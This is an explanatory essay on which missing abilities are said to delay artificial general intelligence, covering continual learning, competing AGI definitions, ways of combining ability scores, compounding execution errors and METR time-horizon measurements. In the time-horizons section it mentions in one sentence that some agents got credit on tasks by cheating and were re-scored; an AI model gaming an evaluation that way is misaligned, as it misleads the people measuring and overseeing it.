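# Named bottlenecks to artificial general intelligence, and what a breakthrough on one would do to timelines

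## Which missing abilities are named, and by whom

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches a well-educated adult across cognitive tasks. Forecasts of when it will arrive, called timelines, vary widely. People who expect a long wait usually point to something current systems cannot do, such as carrying out a plan over weeks, reasoning without elementary mistakes, or learning a job by doing it. On this view, AGI's arrival depends on when researchers close a few specific gaps, called bottlenecks. A breakthrough is a new method that closes or sharply narrows one of these gaps, as opposed to the steady engineering that makes each new model a little better than the last.

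Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, argues in *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* that either models will soon learn on the job by themselves or AGI is not imminent. Most versions of this argument are looser, and they rely on two assumptions that may be wrong. The first is that the list of gaps is complete. *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed for AGI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, says that Hassabis himself does not sound sure he knows the full list. The post suggests asking forecasters to estimate when each missing ability will arrive, and guesses that many would then give later dates for AGI. The second assumption is that each gap is a single problem that one advance could solve.

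### What a model learns, and when

A language model is a very large mathematical formula. Its weights, the adjustable numbers in the formula, hold what the model has learned. During training, software runs enormous amounts of text through the model and repeatedly changes the weights so that the model predicts the next word better. After training, the company releases the model and the weights no longer change, which is why Khoja and Hiscott (2025), in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, call current models "frozen".

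After release, a model can still use whatever is in its context window, such as the user's request, attached documents and the conversation so far. This material can improve its answers within a session without changing its weights, which is called in-context learning. In a June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel describes drafting essays with a model whose suggestions are bad for the first few paragraphs. After he rewrites a paragraph himself and shows it to the model, the next suggestions can be good, but the improvement is lost when the session ends. With continual learning, a model would gain lasting knowledge and skill from experience after training, without losing what it knew before.

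Reinforcement learning also sets the weights, but it uses attempts at problems instead of text. The model tries a problem, a program checks the answer, and training makes attempts like the successful ones more likely. This requires problems with checkable answers, which are plentiful in mathematics and programming. A reasoning model is a language model trained this way that works through a problem at length before it answers. OpenAI released the first ones in 2024. Laboratories have since applied the same method to office work, and Patel's December essay describes a supply chain of companies that build practice environments for web browsers and Excel. He finds this telling because a human hire does not have to rehearse every program in advance.

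An agent is a model that acts in steps, using tools and reading the results before it goes on. Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founders, uses the word for something like an employee or an intern, whereas the programmer Willison (2025), in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, uses it for a model that runs tools in a loop. Because of this difference, Willison could say in October 2025 that good coding agents already existed while Karpathy said that agents did not work, even though the two hardly disagreed.

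An apparent gap in a model's abilities can be partly due to a missing feature in its harness, the software that supplies tools and carries information from one step to the next. The ARC Prize foundation runs ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games that come without instructions. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation gives results for OpenAI's September 2026 model under two harnesses. With the plain harness, the model carried forward only the notes it had chosen to keep, and it scored 62.7% at the highest reasoning setting. With the other, which preserved the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compressed long histories, it scored 98.6% at the same setting.

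### The positions

Most of the people in the table below build or have built AI systems. Demis Hassabis runs Google DeepMind, and his wording comes from a January 2025 interview that the forum post reproduces. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI founder, spoke to Patel in November 2025. The entry for Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner, is Khoja and Hiscott's paraphrase. François Chollet created the ARC tests and co-founded ARC Prize, and his entry is the foundation's definition of AGI. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of the current approach, published *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* with Walter Quattrociocchi and Valerio Capraro. *AGI has NOT been achieved* (2026) relays Capraro's shorter statement of the same case.

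| Who | Missing ability | Wording | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel | Continual learning | Models "don't get better over time the way a human would" | Dwarkesh Podcast |
| Hassabis | Reasoning, planning, memory, consistency; in a later podcast also continual learning and world models | "reasoning, hierarchical planning, long-term memory"; "not consistent across the board" | *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed for AGI* |
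| Karpathy | Intelligence, handling of images and sound, computer use, continual learning | "They don't have continual learning" | Willison |
| Sutskever | Generalization: coping with cases unlike the training data | Models "generalize dramatically worse than people" | Patel |
| LeCun | World models: a grasp of how the physical world behaves | Paraphrase: more fundamental advances may be necessary | Khoja and Hiscott |
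| Chollet | Picking up new skills efficiently | AGI is the "ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can" | ARC Prize |
| Marcus | Flexibility and reliability outside tests | "real world flexibility"; in Capraro's version, "robustness, generalization, and reliability" | Quattrociocchi and colleagues; *AGI has NOT been achieved* |

Continual learning comes up most often, and Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* adds Sutskever to those who regard it as a major bottleneck, but they may not all mean the same thing by it. Karpathy complains that you cannot tell a model something and have it remember. Patel wants AI to do what his human editors do, which is notice small things, think about what went wrong and get better at the job over months. A searchable record of past sessions would address much of Karpathy's complaint but little of Patel's. Hassabis, according to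 the forum post, sometimes seems to use "long-term memory" and "continual learning" interchangeably. Anyone who claims to have solved continual learning will therefore need to specify which of these problems they have solved.

These statements also go out of date quickly, so a quotation from 2025 is good evidence only of what an informed person found missing at the time. Hassabis listed reasoning as missing in January 2025; by October, Khoja and Hiscott thought that reasoning models approached human fluency and precision, at least in text. Wiblin (2026) reports in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* that Karpathy completely reversed his low opinion of agents after about two months. ARC Prize had expected AI systems to keep needing far more moves than people to work out an unfamiliar game, but under the more generous harness, Astra needed fewer moves than the median human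 player on 96% of levels.

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in a reply beneath the June essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, argued that something other than learning on the job was the limit for most useful tasks. He wrote that in autonomous software engineering, the models of the time could not match people who had three hours, usually because the models were bad agents or were confused. He accepted that learning might well be the limit for Patel's podcasting chores.

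The academic survey *A Taxonomy of Cognitive Capability Gaps in Generative and Agentic AI* (Akinrele, Penchala and colleagues, 2026) sorts the literature differently, into five groups: keeping a persistent state, pursuing goals, monitoring oneself, interacting with an environment, and learning and adapting. The table above has no separate row for self-monitoring, which covers recognising one's own uncertainty and catching one's own errors. The researchers based the groups on their reading of the literature, not on measurement, so the groups show how specialists divide the problem but give little evidence about which gap is largest.

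### Two definitions, two sets of bottlenecks

Whether a given gap stands between current systems and AGI depends on how AGI is defined. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a system that equals or surpasses a well-educated adult in both the range of its mental abilities and its skill at each. The paper divides cognition into ten abilities, based on the leading psychological theory of human abilities, and adapts the tests that psychologists use on people to measure them. A system must get full marks on all ten to qualify as AGI.

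The standard economic alternative is the definition in OpenAI's Charter, which describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* separates this into two requirements: breadth across kinds of work, and enough autonomy to work without a person directing each step.

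Hendrycks and colleagues name long-term memory storage as perhaps the most significant bottleneck. A company can work around it by loading its entire codebase into a model's context window, and if the model then does the programming, it meets the economic definition for that job. Hendrycks and colleagues call this a "capability contortion" because a large working memory covers for the absence of lasting memory. They argue that the workaround is inefficient and breaks down on work that needs days or weeks of accumulated context. If they are right, it will eventually fail on the economic definition too, but until then the lack of lasting memory is only an inconvenience under that definition.

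The psychometric tests used by Hendrycks and colleagues include judging which of two notes is higher, but a system that couldn't do this could still do most paid work. They deliberately leave out motor skills, while OpenAI's Charter makes no exception for physical labour. Read literally, this means clumsy robots could delay AGI under the Charter's definition but not under theirs. Running a project unsupervised for a month is central to the Charter's definition, whereas the psychometric tests cover planning only as one narrow part of reasoning. Hendrycks and colleagues state that their score does not directly predict automation.

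Under the economic definition, the threshold for AGI could also move while the AI stayed the same. Rebecca Johnson, an AI evaluation researcher at the University of Sydney, told Information Age that what counts as economically valuable depends on wages, regulation, institutions and what societies choose to reward. A list of cognitive tests avoids this problem, but Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, suspects that a system with full marks would still fall short, because some abilities are hard to turn into a test.

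### Has AGI already arrived?

If AGI already exists, no bottlenecks to it remain. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that he personally believed the company had reached AGI. Fried (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, reports that Brockman left users to decide whether Astra qualified. Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, quotes a report of the same briefing in which Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and, when asked whether this was a formal declaration, a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Business Standard pointed out that OpenAI's launch materials did not formally claim AGI. Days earlier, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had dismissed AGI as an "irrelevant marketing term", while allowing that it was "sort of" here.

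Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, was less guarded and wrote that AGI had arrived. Marcus answered that Huang had offered neither evidence nor a definition. Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* reports that Marcus put forward ten criteria, of which, on his count, Astra met one or two. In *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, Forrester accuses Marcus of moving the goalposts. Marcus co-wrote the psychometric definition but used a different list here, and Forrester thinks several items on that list describe superintelligence. That criticism is fair, but it doesn't support Huang's claim, because he never said what he meant by AGI.

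Other researchers disagree because they define AGI differently. In Musser's *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google treats generality and level of intelligence as separate. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate, so he thinks AGI arrived years ago with language models. Joscha Bach, an early AGI researcher, replies in effect that a truly intelligent system would not need to read the whole internet first. Ben Goertzel, another AGI pioneer, uses Astra and finds it faster than he is but lacking a creative spark. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales told Information Age that he would be very surprised if nobody found trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot.

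Some of this is a disagreement over a word, but the two definitions above give that word specific meanings, and the evidence does not show that Astra meets either. The psychometric claim needs a score across all ten abilities. In August 2026, the newest score on the page that Hendrycks and colleagues keep for their definition was still 57%, for GPT-5, a model from a year before. On the economic claim, Business Standard reports OpenAI's own figures: 59.3% on a benchmark of realistic office tasks and 41.4% on one that tests whether a model can automate a workflow of several steps. Without a human score for comparison, those figures do not refute Brockman, but they are far from showing that a system outperforms people at most paid work. ARC Prize, whose test produced the most striking score of the launch, called Astra meaningful progress but declined to call it AGI.

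### Three grades of advance

Naming a gap does not tell us how hard it is to close. Khoja and Hiscott offer a scale for this. Adam Khoja is a co-author of the psychometric definition, though he speaks for himself in the article. They distinguish three grades of advance:

- Business-as-usual research and engineering, which improves systems in increments.
- A standard breakthrough, about as large as the one that gave OpenAI the first reasoning models in 2024.
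- A paradigm shift, which reshapes the whole field, as pretrained Transformers did. The Transformer is the network design beneath most current language models.

Khoja and Hiscott then go through the abilities on which GPT-5 lost points. Visual reasoning, audio, speed, working memory and hallucination (the confident statement of falsehoods) seem to them to need only business-as-usual progress, because scores were already rising or laboratories had barely tried to improve them. The one exception is continual learning, which they expect to take a standard breakthrough but probably not a paradigm shift.

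The scale is useful mainly because it shows where people disagree. LeCun and Khoja agree that models understand physical events poorly. LeCun thinks this may need a fundamental fix, while Khoja and Hiscott would not be surprised if ordinary engineering brought large gains, arguing that general progress tends to improve many abilities at once. In October 2025 they had little direct evidence for this, since the best models did only slightly better than chance on the intuitive physics test they cite.

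The grades are judgments. We know how large a step the first reasoning models were because we have seen what followed, but we can't yet know that about an advance that hasn't happened. Patel doubts that continual learning will arrive all at once. In a later essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, he compares it with in-context learning, which became widely known with OpenAI's GPT-3 and has been improving ever since. He expects a lab to release a first version that deserves the name, followed by years of work before it reaches human level. In that case, a standard breakthrough would start to close the gap, and business-as-usual engineering would have to close the rest.

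## When one weak ability limits the whole system

Khoja and Hiscott's scale ranks gaps by how hard they are to close, but a gap can be hard to close without limiting anything else. GPT-5's zero for musical judgment, for example, is a weakness that doesn't limit its other abilities. A binding constraint is a bottleneck whose removal would improve the whole system now, while removing the others would not. If one station on an assembly line handles 30 cars an hour and every other station handles 60, the slow station is the binding constraint. Only speeding up that station would raise output right away.

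The abilities of an AI system may instead combine like the events in a decathlon, where an athlete who throws the javelin badly can make up the points by running fast. In that case, no single gap would determine when AGI arrives. But if the weakest ability limits the whole system, as the slowest station limits an assembly line, one gap could delay AGI for years, and a breakthrough on any other ability would not bring it sooner.

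### The ten-ability score

*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) observes that AI researchers have mostly argued about general intelligence without drawing on psychologists' work on it. Hendrycks and colleagues did draw on it, taking their list of abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory. That theory rests on more than a century of giving people many different tests and looking for groups of tests whose scores rise and fall together. Psychologists treat each group as a sign of one broad ability. Their paper scores ten abilities, each worth up to 10%, for a maximum total of 100%.

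| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

The zero scores for memory storage come from tests that most people would find ordinary. An evaluator teaches the system a cipher and gives it a name, or shows it a 3,000-word story, then tests what it remembers after 48 hours' worth of other experiences. This recall test must take place in a new session with external tools switched off, so a model with frozen weights has no record of the earlier material.

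As of August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues had listed no score for a 2026 model on their page. Anyone can grade a newer system by hand, though, because the definition is a list of tasks rather than a fixed set of questions. Some of GPT-5's scores probably no longer reflect what current systems can do. For example, one of its zeros was for adaptation, which means working out a hidden rule from feedback and dropping it when the rule changes. The paper links that skill to ARC-AGI-3, on which Astra did well.

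A perfect score is also harder to reach than the phrase "well-educated adult" suggests. Full marks on the induction tests require performance at the 90th percentile of humans, so many well-educated adults would score below 100%. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that a perfect score describes a highly proficient person, and that other weightings would be reasonable.

### Average, product and minimum

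Hendrycks and colleagues average the ten scores, so ten points gained on mathematics cancel out ten lost on memory. Under the minimum rule, the system's overall score is its lowest score, however high the others are.

The geometric mean lies between the two. To get it, you multiply the ten scores together and take the tenth root, which brings the result back to a scale of 0 to 100. Raising one score from 20 to 40 increases the mean by the same proportion as raising it from 50 to 100, and a single zero makes the mean zero. Multiplying makes sense for jobs that need several abilities in turn. If a job has three steps and each succeeds 90% of the time, independently of the others, the whole job succeeds 73% of the time. If one step succeeds only 10% of the time, the figure falls to 8%.

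This table applies the three rules to GPT-5's scores, with each ability converted to a percentage.

| | Average | Geometric mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 as scored | 57 | 0 | 0 |
| Memory storage raised to 30 | 60 | 54 | 30 |
| Memory storage perfect | 67 | 61 | 30 |
| Speed perfect, memory storage still zero | 64 | 0 | 0 |
| Both perfect | 74 | 69 | 40 |

Perfect memory storage adds only ten points to the average. Under the minimum rule, it raises the system's score from 0 to 30, where speed becomes the limit. Improving memory storage beyond 30 does not raise the minimum further. If speed were also perfect, the minimum would rise to 40, where working memory, memory retrieval and visual processing are tied. No single breakthrough would then raise the minimum, because all three abilities would have to improve.

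Hendrycks and colleagues warn that their average score can hide a serious weakness. They compare a mind to an engine whose weakest components limit its power, and say that a system scoring 90% overall but zero on memory storage would have a kind of amnesia. They therefore recommend publishing all ten scores alongside the total. Khoja and Hiscott go further and call the full system "arguably only as strong as its weakest link".

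Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, builds that objection into the score. He uses the generalized mean, a formula with an adjustable exponent, *p*, that includes all three rules as special cases:

$$\text{AGI}_p = \left(\frac{s_1^p + s_2^p + \dots + s_{10}^p}{10}\right)^{1/p}$$

Here $s_1$ to $s_{10}$ are the ten scores. The formula gives the ordinary average when *p* is 1 and the harmonic mean when *p* is −1. It approaches the geometric mean as *p* approaches 0, and the minimum as *p* falls towards minus infinity. Weak scores lower the harmonic mean more than they lower the geometric mean. Fourati used a version of the scores in which GPT-5 has an ordinary average of 58%, a geometric mean of 16% and a harmonic mean of 0%. He then averaged the formula's results over every value of *p* from −1 to 1, which gave 24% for GPT-5 and 7% for GPT-4.

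Fourati is right that the average hides the zero, but his numbers depend heavily on technical choices. The geometric mean of a list containing a zero is zero, and GPT-5 gets 16 only because he replaces each zero with one millionth. Replacing each zero with one thousandth would have given 31. The combined score of 24 depends on where the range of *p* starts. If he had started it at −2 instead of −1, GPT-5 would have scored about 16, because the formula gives scores near zero at the added values.

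He also simulates a model he labels "GPT-6?", which is GPT-5 with its memory storage score raised from 0 to 30. It is unrelated to Astra. The average rises by three points, while the geometric mean rises from 16 to about 55. Most of that increase in the geometric mean comes from moving the storage score above the floor, so it is a poor measure of how much more useful such a model would be.

As outside support for GPT-5's score of 24, Fourati notes that versions of the model scored 10% and 18% on ARC-AGI-2, an earlier set of abstract puzzles, and that 24 is closer to those results than 58 is. This is weak evidence, because a percentage of puzzles solved is a different quantity from a percentage of human ability, and ARC-AGI-2 mainly tests reasoning.

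### What the scores cannot settle

A deeper problem with the minimum rule is that its result depends on how finely you divide the abilities. The result tables in the definition paper break the ten abilities into 47 narrower ones, and GPT-5 scored zero on 18 of them, including musical judgment, keeping a beat and spatial scanning. If the minimum rule were applied at that level, GPT-5 would still score zero overall even with perfect memory storage, because of its zeros on abilities such as keeping a beat. Fourati shows a milder version of the same effect. When he replaces the average inside on-the-spot reasoning with a weighted geometric mean, GPT-5's score for that ability falls from 70 to 19, mainly because of the zero for adaptation.

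*A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues, 2026) reduces the ten abilities to two, accumulated knowledge and reasoning about new problems, to keep the mathematics manageable. Memory storage then no longer has its own score, so its zero is hidden.

GPT-5's speed score shows why the ability with the lowest score may not be the one that limits a system most. GPT-5 scored 30% because it passed three of the ten speed tests, those for reading, writing and simple arithmetic, which it does much faster than people. It failed the tests that involve images, sound or moving a pointer. Those failures could hold back an assistant that operates a computer screen but would hardly matter for one that drafts contracts.

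Fourati's case for a strict rule rests partly on evidence about people. Someone who does well on one broad ability tends to do well on the others, and a limited working memory can hold back reasoning. The same dependence may not exist in machines. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics with no memory storage, so a model can solve mathematics problems in one sitting without that ability.

Language models' scores on different benchmarks also seem less correlated than they used to be. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) reports that on a set of four benchmarks, a single underlying factor accounted for 92% of the differences between models in 2023 and 2024, but 64% once reasoning models arrived. Four benchmarks is a small sample, but a single total score is probably less informative about a model than it once was. The paper also warns that a correlation between abilities does not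 reveal the mechanism that connects them. Showing that one ability limits another requires changing the first and measuring the effect on the second.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) assesses how well the definition could settle a dispute over AGI. It endorses the definition's use of a list fixed in advance, since nobody can then drop an ability after seeing that a favoured system lacks it. However, the definition does not require a system to carry its abilities over to unfamiliar conditions, which Chollet and Sutskever think is missing. It also does not state whether a system may wait for someone to prompt each performance.

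### Workarounds

A workaround uses a strength to cover for a missing ability, as when a long context window substitutes for lasting memory. Hendrycks and colleagues give web search as another example. When a model misremembers facts, software can find relevant documents and put them in its context window, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. They argue that this hides two separate weaknesses. The model still can't reliably retrieve what its weights already hold, and it has no store of its own experiences that it can update.

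A workaround improves a system's performance on the job, but its score for the missing ability stays at zero. The memory tests forbid external tools, so a system with excellent notes gets the same zero as a system with none. This scoring is reasonable for judging whether a machine has the abilities of a human mind, but an employer learns very little from it.

Workarounds can therefore mislead a forecaster in either direction. Hendrycks and colleagues worry that people will mistake workarounds for real breadth and expect AGI too soon. A forecaster could also expect AGI too late by waiting for a breakthrough that isn't needed. If notes and context windows improve enough, systems could do most paid work, and so count as AGI under the economic definition, without ever learning in the human sense.

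Hendrycks and colleagues say long context is a workaround that holds up only for days or weeks of work, partly because too much material overloads the model's attention. They do not measure this limit, and it could move as models improve. Because the workaround has a limit, the same gap can hold a system back on one job and not on another. An assistant that answers a legal question in a single session may never run into the gap, while one that has to learn an editor's taste over months will run into it almost immediately.

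### Three tests of a claimed constraint

The most direct way to test whether one weak ability limits a system is to supply that ability from outside and see what improves. Khoja and Hiscott describe models that did worse than most people on Raven's Progressive Matrices, an intelligence test in which you work out which shape completes a pattern. When researchers described the same puzzles in words, the best models scored 15 to 40 points higher and beat most people. An engineer also enlarged some ARC puzzles without changing their logic, and the models' performance dropped sharply. Both results suggest that the models' mistakes, which looked like poor reasoning, came largely from trouble seeing the puzzles.

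Outside help rarely supplies only the missing ability. Someone who describes a puzzle in words also chooses which shapes to mention, and that choice may be part of solving it. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) links Astra's gain of more than 35 points on ARC-AGI-3 to an adapter that preserved its reasoning between requests, but the adapter also compressed long histories, so the gain may not come from preserved reasoning alone. A negative result can mislead too. If giving a model a notebook doesn't help, lasting memory might still be the constraint, because a notebook is a poor substitute for having learned something.

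Researchers can also examine failures to check whether the suspected gap caused them. For *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize staff reviewed 160 recordings of the two models attempting the games, with each move shown beside the model's written reasoning. The scores, 0.43% and 0.18%, showed only that both models failed almost completely, but the recordings let staff look for where an attempt went wrong.

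But a single failure can have several causes, and the first mistake may hide others that would have come later. When Greenblatt wrote that models fell short because they were "confused", the confusion could have come from poor reasoning, poor memory or both. A model's written reasoning may also leave out what produced a move. And researchers can study failures only on jobs that people assigned. If nobody trusts a model with a three-month project, the records will contain no failures on projects of that length, however serious its lack of memory.

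The slowest test is to see whether progress stalls while the gap stays open. The total score more than doubled from GPT-4 to GPT-5, although memory storage, memory retrieval and speed did not gain a point, so none of these three gaps was stopping overall improvement in those years. Under the minimum rule, both models score zero, which would mean no progress. That is hard to reconcile with how much more GPT-5 could do.

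A weak ability that hasn't stopped progress so far could still do so later. Progress can continue because a workaround is holding, or because the tests in use fit inside one session and don't measure the missing ability. It can also stall for unrelated reasons, such as a shortage of money or computing power. And a weakness may limit progress only at a late stage. From GPT-5's 57%, a system could gain another 33 points with memory storage still at zero, so this test's average score might not reveal the problem until it reached 90%.

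## Planning and carrying out long tasks

AI systems fail more often on long tasks than on short ones. Commentators often merge two explanations for this, that models cannot make a good long plan and that they cannot carry out even a perfect plan without a mistake that ruins the result. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) defines planning as deciding what steps to take and in what order, and execution as carrying those steps out. A flight-booking agent that never thinks to check the baggage allowance has made a planning error, while one that checks the allowance but misreads it has made an execution error. The difference matters for timelines because a breakthrough in planning would not help a system that fails at execution.

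### How errors compound

Execution is the easier of the two to treat mathematically. Suppose a task has *n* steps, a model gets each one right with probability *p*, the steps are independent, and a single mistake ruins the task. The model then completes the task with probability $p^n$. Setting this equal to one half gives the length at which the model succeeds half the time:

$$n_{50} = \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln p}$$

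When *p* is 0.99, this comes to 69 steps. When *p* is 0.999, it comes to 693.

Pessimists and optimists both use this formula. LeCun made the pessimistic case in a 2023 slide headed "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". An autoregressive model produces text piece by piece, with each piece depending on the ones before, so he argued that a long enough answer will almost certainly go wrong somewhere. Sinha and colleagues point out that the same formula makes small improvements very valuable. A rise in accuracy from 99% to 99.9% would look negligible on a test of single steps, but it would let a model complete tasks ten times longer.

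Both readings assume that the model never repairs a mistake. Let *r* be the share of mistakes that it notices and fixes before they do harm. The chance of a ruinous mistake at each step then falls from $1-p$ to $(1-p)(1-r)$, with these results for the 50% length:

| Chance of a mistake at each step | No repairs | Half repaired | Nine in ten repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 7 steps | 14 steps | 69 steps |
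| 1 in 100 | 69 steps | 138 steps | 693 steps |
| 1 in 1,000 | 693 steps | 1,386 steps | 6,931 steps |

The table assumes that repairs take no steps, so repairing nine mistakes in ten is as good as making a tenth as many. If each repair instead takes ten steps, which are as error-prone as any others, a model that errs once in a hundred steps loses little, since its 693 steps fall to roughly 630. A model that errs once in ten steps makes, on average, one new mistake during every repair, and may never finish. Recovery therefore helps most when a model is already fairly reliable. It also depends on how soon the work exposes a mistake. When a program crashes, the model can see that something is wrong, but a bad assumption in a sales forecast may go unnoticed for months.

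### Failing with the plan in hand

Sinha and colleagues tested execution separately from planning and knowledge. They gave each model a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. At every turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The researchers chose the words, so the model had nothing to plan, and the dictionary was in its context window, so it needed no outside knowledge.

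All but the smallest models got the first step right almost every time. But even for the best performer in this experiment, the largest Qwen3 model tested, the chance of having made no mistakes fell below 50% within 15 turns. Its accuracy per step started near 100% and fell as the run went on. A constant accuracy of about 95.5% per step would have produced the same result.

To find out why, the researchers rewrote the record of earlier turns. With only correct answers in the record, accuracy at turn 100 was still lower than at the start because the context was longer. Accuracy dropped further as they inserted more wrong answers, an effect they call self-conditioning. They attribute it to training, which teaches a model to continue text in the most likely way, and the most likely continuation of a record full of mistakes is another mistake. Models with more than 200 billion weights showed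 almost no context-length effect over 100 turns, but they still showed self-conditioning.

Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on kept a stable accuracy at turn 100 even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. This may be because reinforcement learning rewards success at the task instead of predicting likely text. It may also be because the software deletes the model's reasoning from earlier turns, so the model reasons afresh each time. The second explanation has some support, since removing the earlier history also helped models without reasoning.

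The researchers then tested how many numbers a model could add in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. Without written reasoning, even very large models could add only a handful. With it, GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If GPT-5's errors were independent, it made about one mistake per 10,000 additions.

This is a toy task, and a model with tools would write a program to do the sum. Sinha and colleagues accept that doing well on it is necessary but not sufficient for long real-world work. But their result weakens a common inference by other researchers, who saw reasoning models fail on lengthened puzzles and concluded that the models' reasoning was an illusion. In those experiments, the models followed the right procedure for many steps before making a mistake, which is hard to explain if they had no plan.

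### Time horizons

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, measures how well AI models perform on longer and more realistic work. It introduced its measure, the time horizon, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). A model's time horizon is how long skilled humans take on tasks that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%.

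METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the organisation first pays professionals to attempt each task and averages the times of those who succeed, using estimates for tasks without reliable times. An agent then attempts every task six times. METR fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the human time, on a logarithmic scale, and the 50% horizon is the human time at which that chance is 50%. A two-hour horizon therefore measures the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the agent works, and agents usually finish sooner than people do. Reviewers also look for runs in which an agent got credit by cheating and re-score them, so the result depends partly on their judgment.

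The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The professionals have never seen the project, so a "two-hour task" is one that would take a new hire two hours, though someone who knows the code might need much less.

Most of the figures up to Claude Opus 4.6, a model from the AI company Anthropic, come from Lee (2026), *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. The figure for Opus 4.5 comes from The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*, and the one for Claude Mythos Preview comes from Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*. The evidence for the last row is weaker because Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays the figure from a report in The Information.

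| Model | Date | 50% time horizon | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds | – |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | – |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes | – |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Late 2025 | 4 hours 49 minutes | Upper limit above 20 hours |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | About 6 hours | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
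| Claude Mythos Preview | May 2026 | Roughly 16 hours | At the edge of what METR could measure |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | About a working week | Measured with newly added, longer tasks |

The growth is too large to be an artefact, but the recent values are imprecise. To locate the point where a model starts to fail, METR needs tasks that the model fails, and by early 2026 it was running out of them. David Rein of METR wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." METR added Mythos Preview to its chart in May with a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had.

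Choices about method also affect a model's estimated time horizon, even when the model itself hasn't changed. METR first estimated GPT-5's 50% horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes. In January, METR (2026) enlarged the set of tasks, which raised that estimate by 55%. In March, METR (2026) corrected a statistical mistake, which lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November update, addresses the shortage of hard tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds tasks estimated to take people far longer than the original ones, and more open-ended work, on which the models did worse. The exponential trend continued on tasks that a program can check.

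### The half-life model

A model with an eight-hour horizon has a 50% chance of finishing a day's work. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, explains why it can't reliably finish two days' work by doing this twice. If it has a 50% chance of getting through each day, it has only a 25% chance of getting through both.

Ord proposed that an agent has a constant hazard rate, meaning that its chance of failing in the next minute of human-equivalent work is the same however far it has got. Radioactive atoms decay in this way, so the 50% horizon $T_{50}$ works like a half-life. An agent completes a task of length *t* with probability

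$$S(t) = 2^{-t/T_{50}}$$

In this model, the 80% horizon is $\ln 0.8 / \ln 0.5$, or 0.32, times the 50% horizon. The 99% horizon is about one seventieth of the 50% horizon, and each further nine of reliability (99.9%, then 99.99%) divides the horizon by ten. The model fitted METR's early data about as well as METR's own curve did, with one adjustable parameter instead of two. Ord took this as indirect evidence that long tasks are chains of subtasks that must all succeed, and that agents were poor at recovering from earlier mistakes.

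Claude Opus 4.5 did not fit the half-life model. From its 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, the model predicts an 80% horizon of about 93 minutes, but METR measured 27 minutes, so Opus 4.5 did worse on short tasks than predicted. Starting instead from 80% success at 27 minutes, the model predicts about 9% success at 4 hours 49 minutes, far below the 50% on METR's curve.

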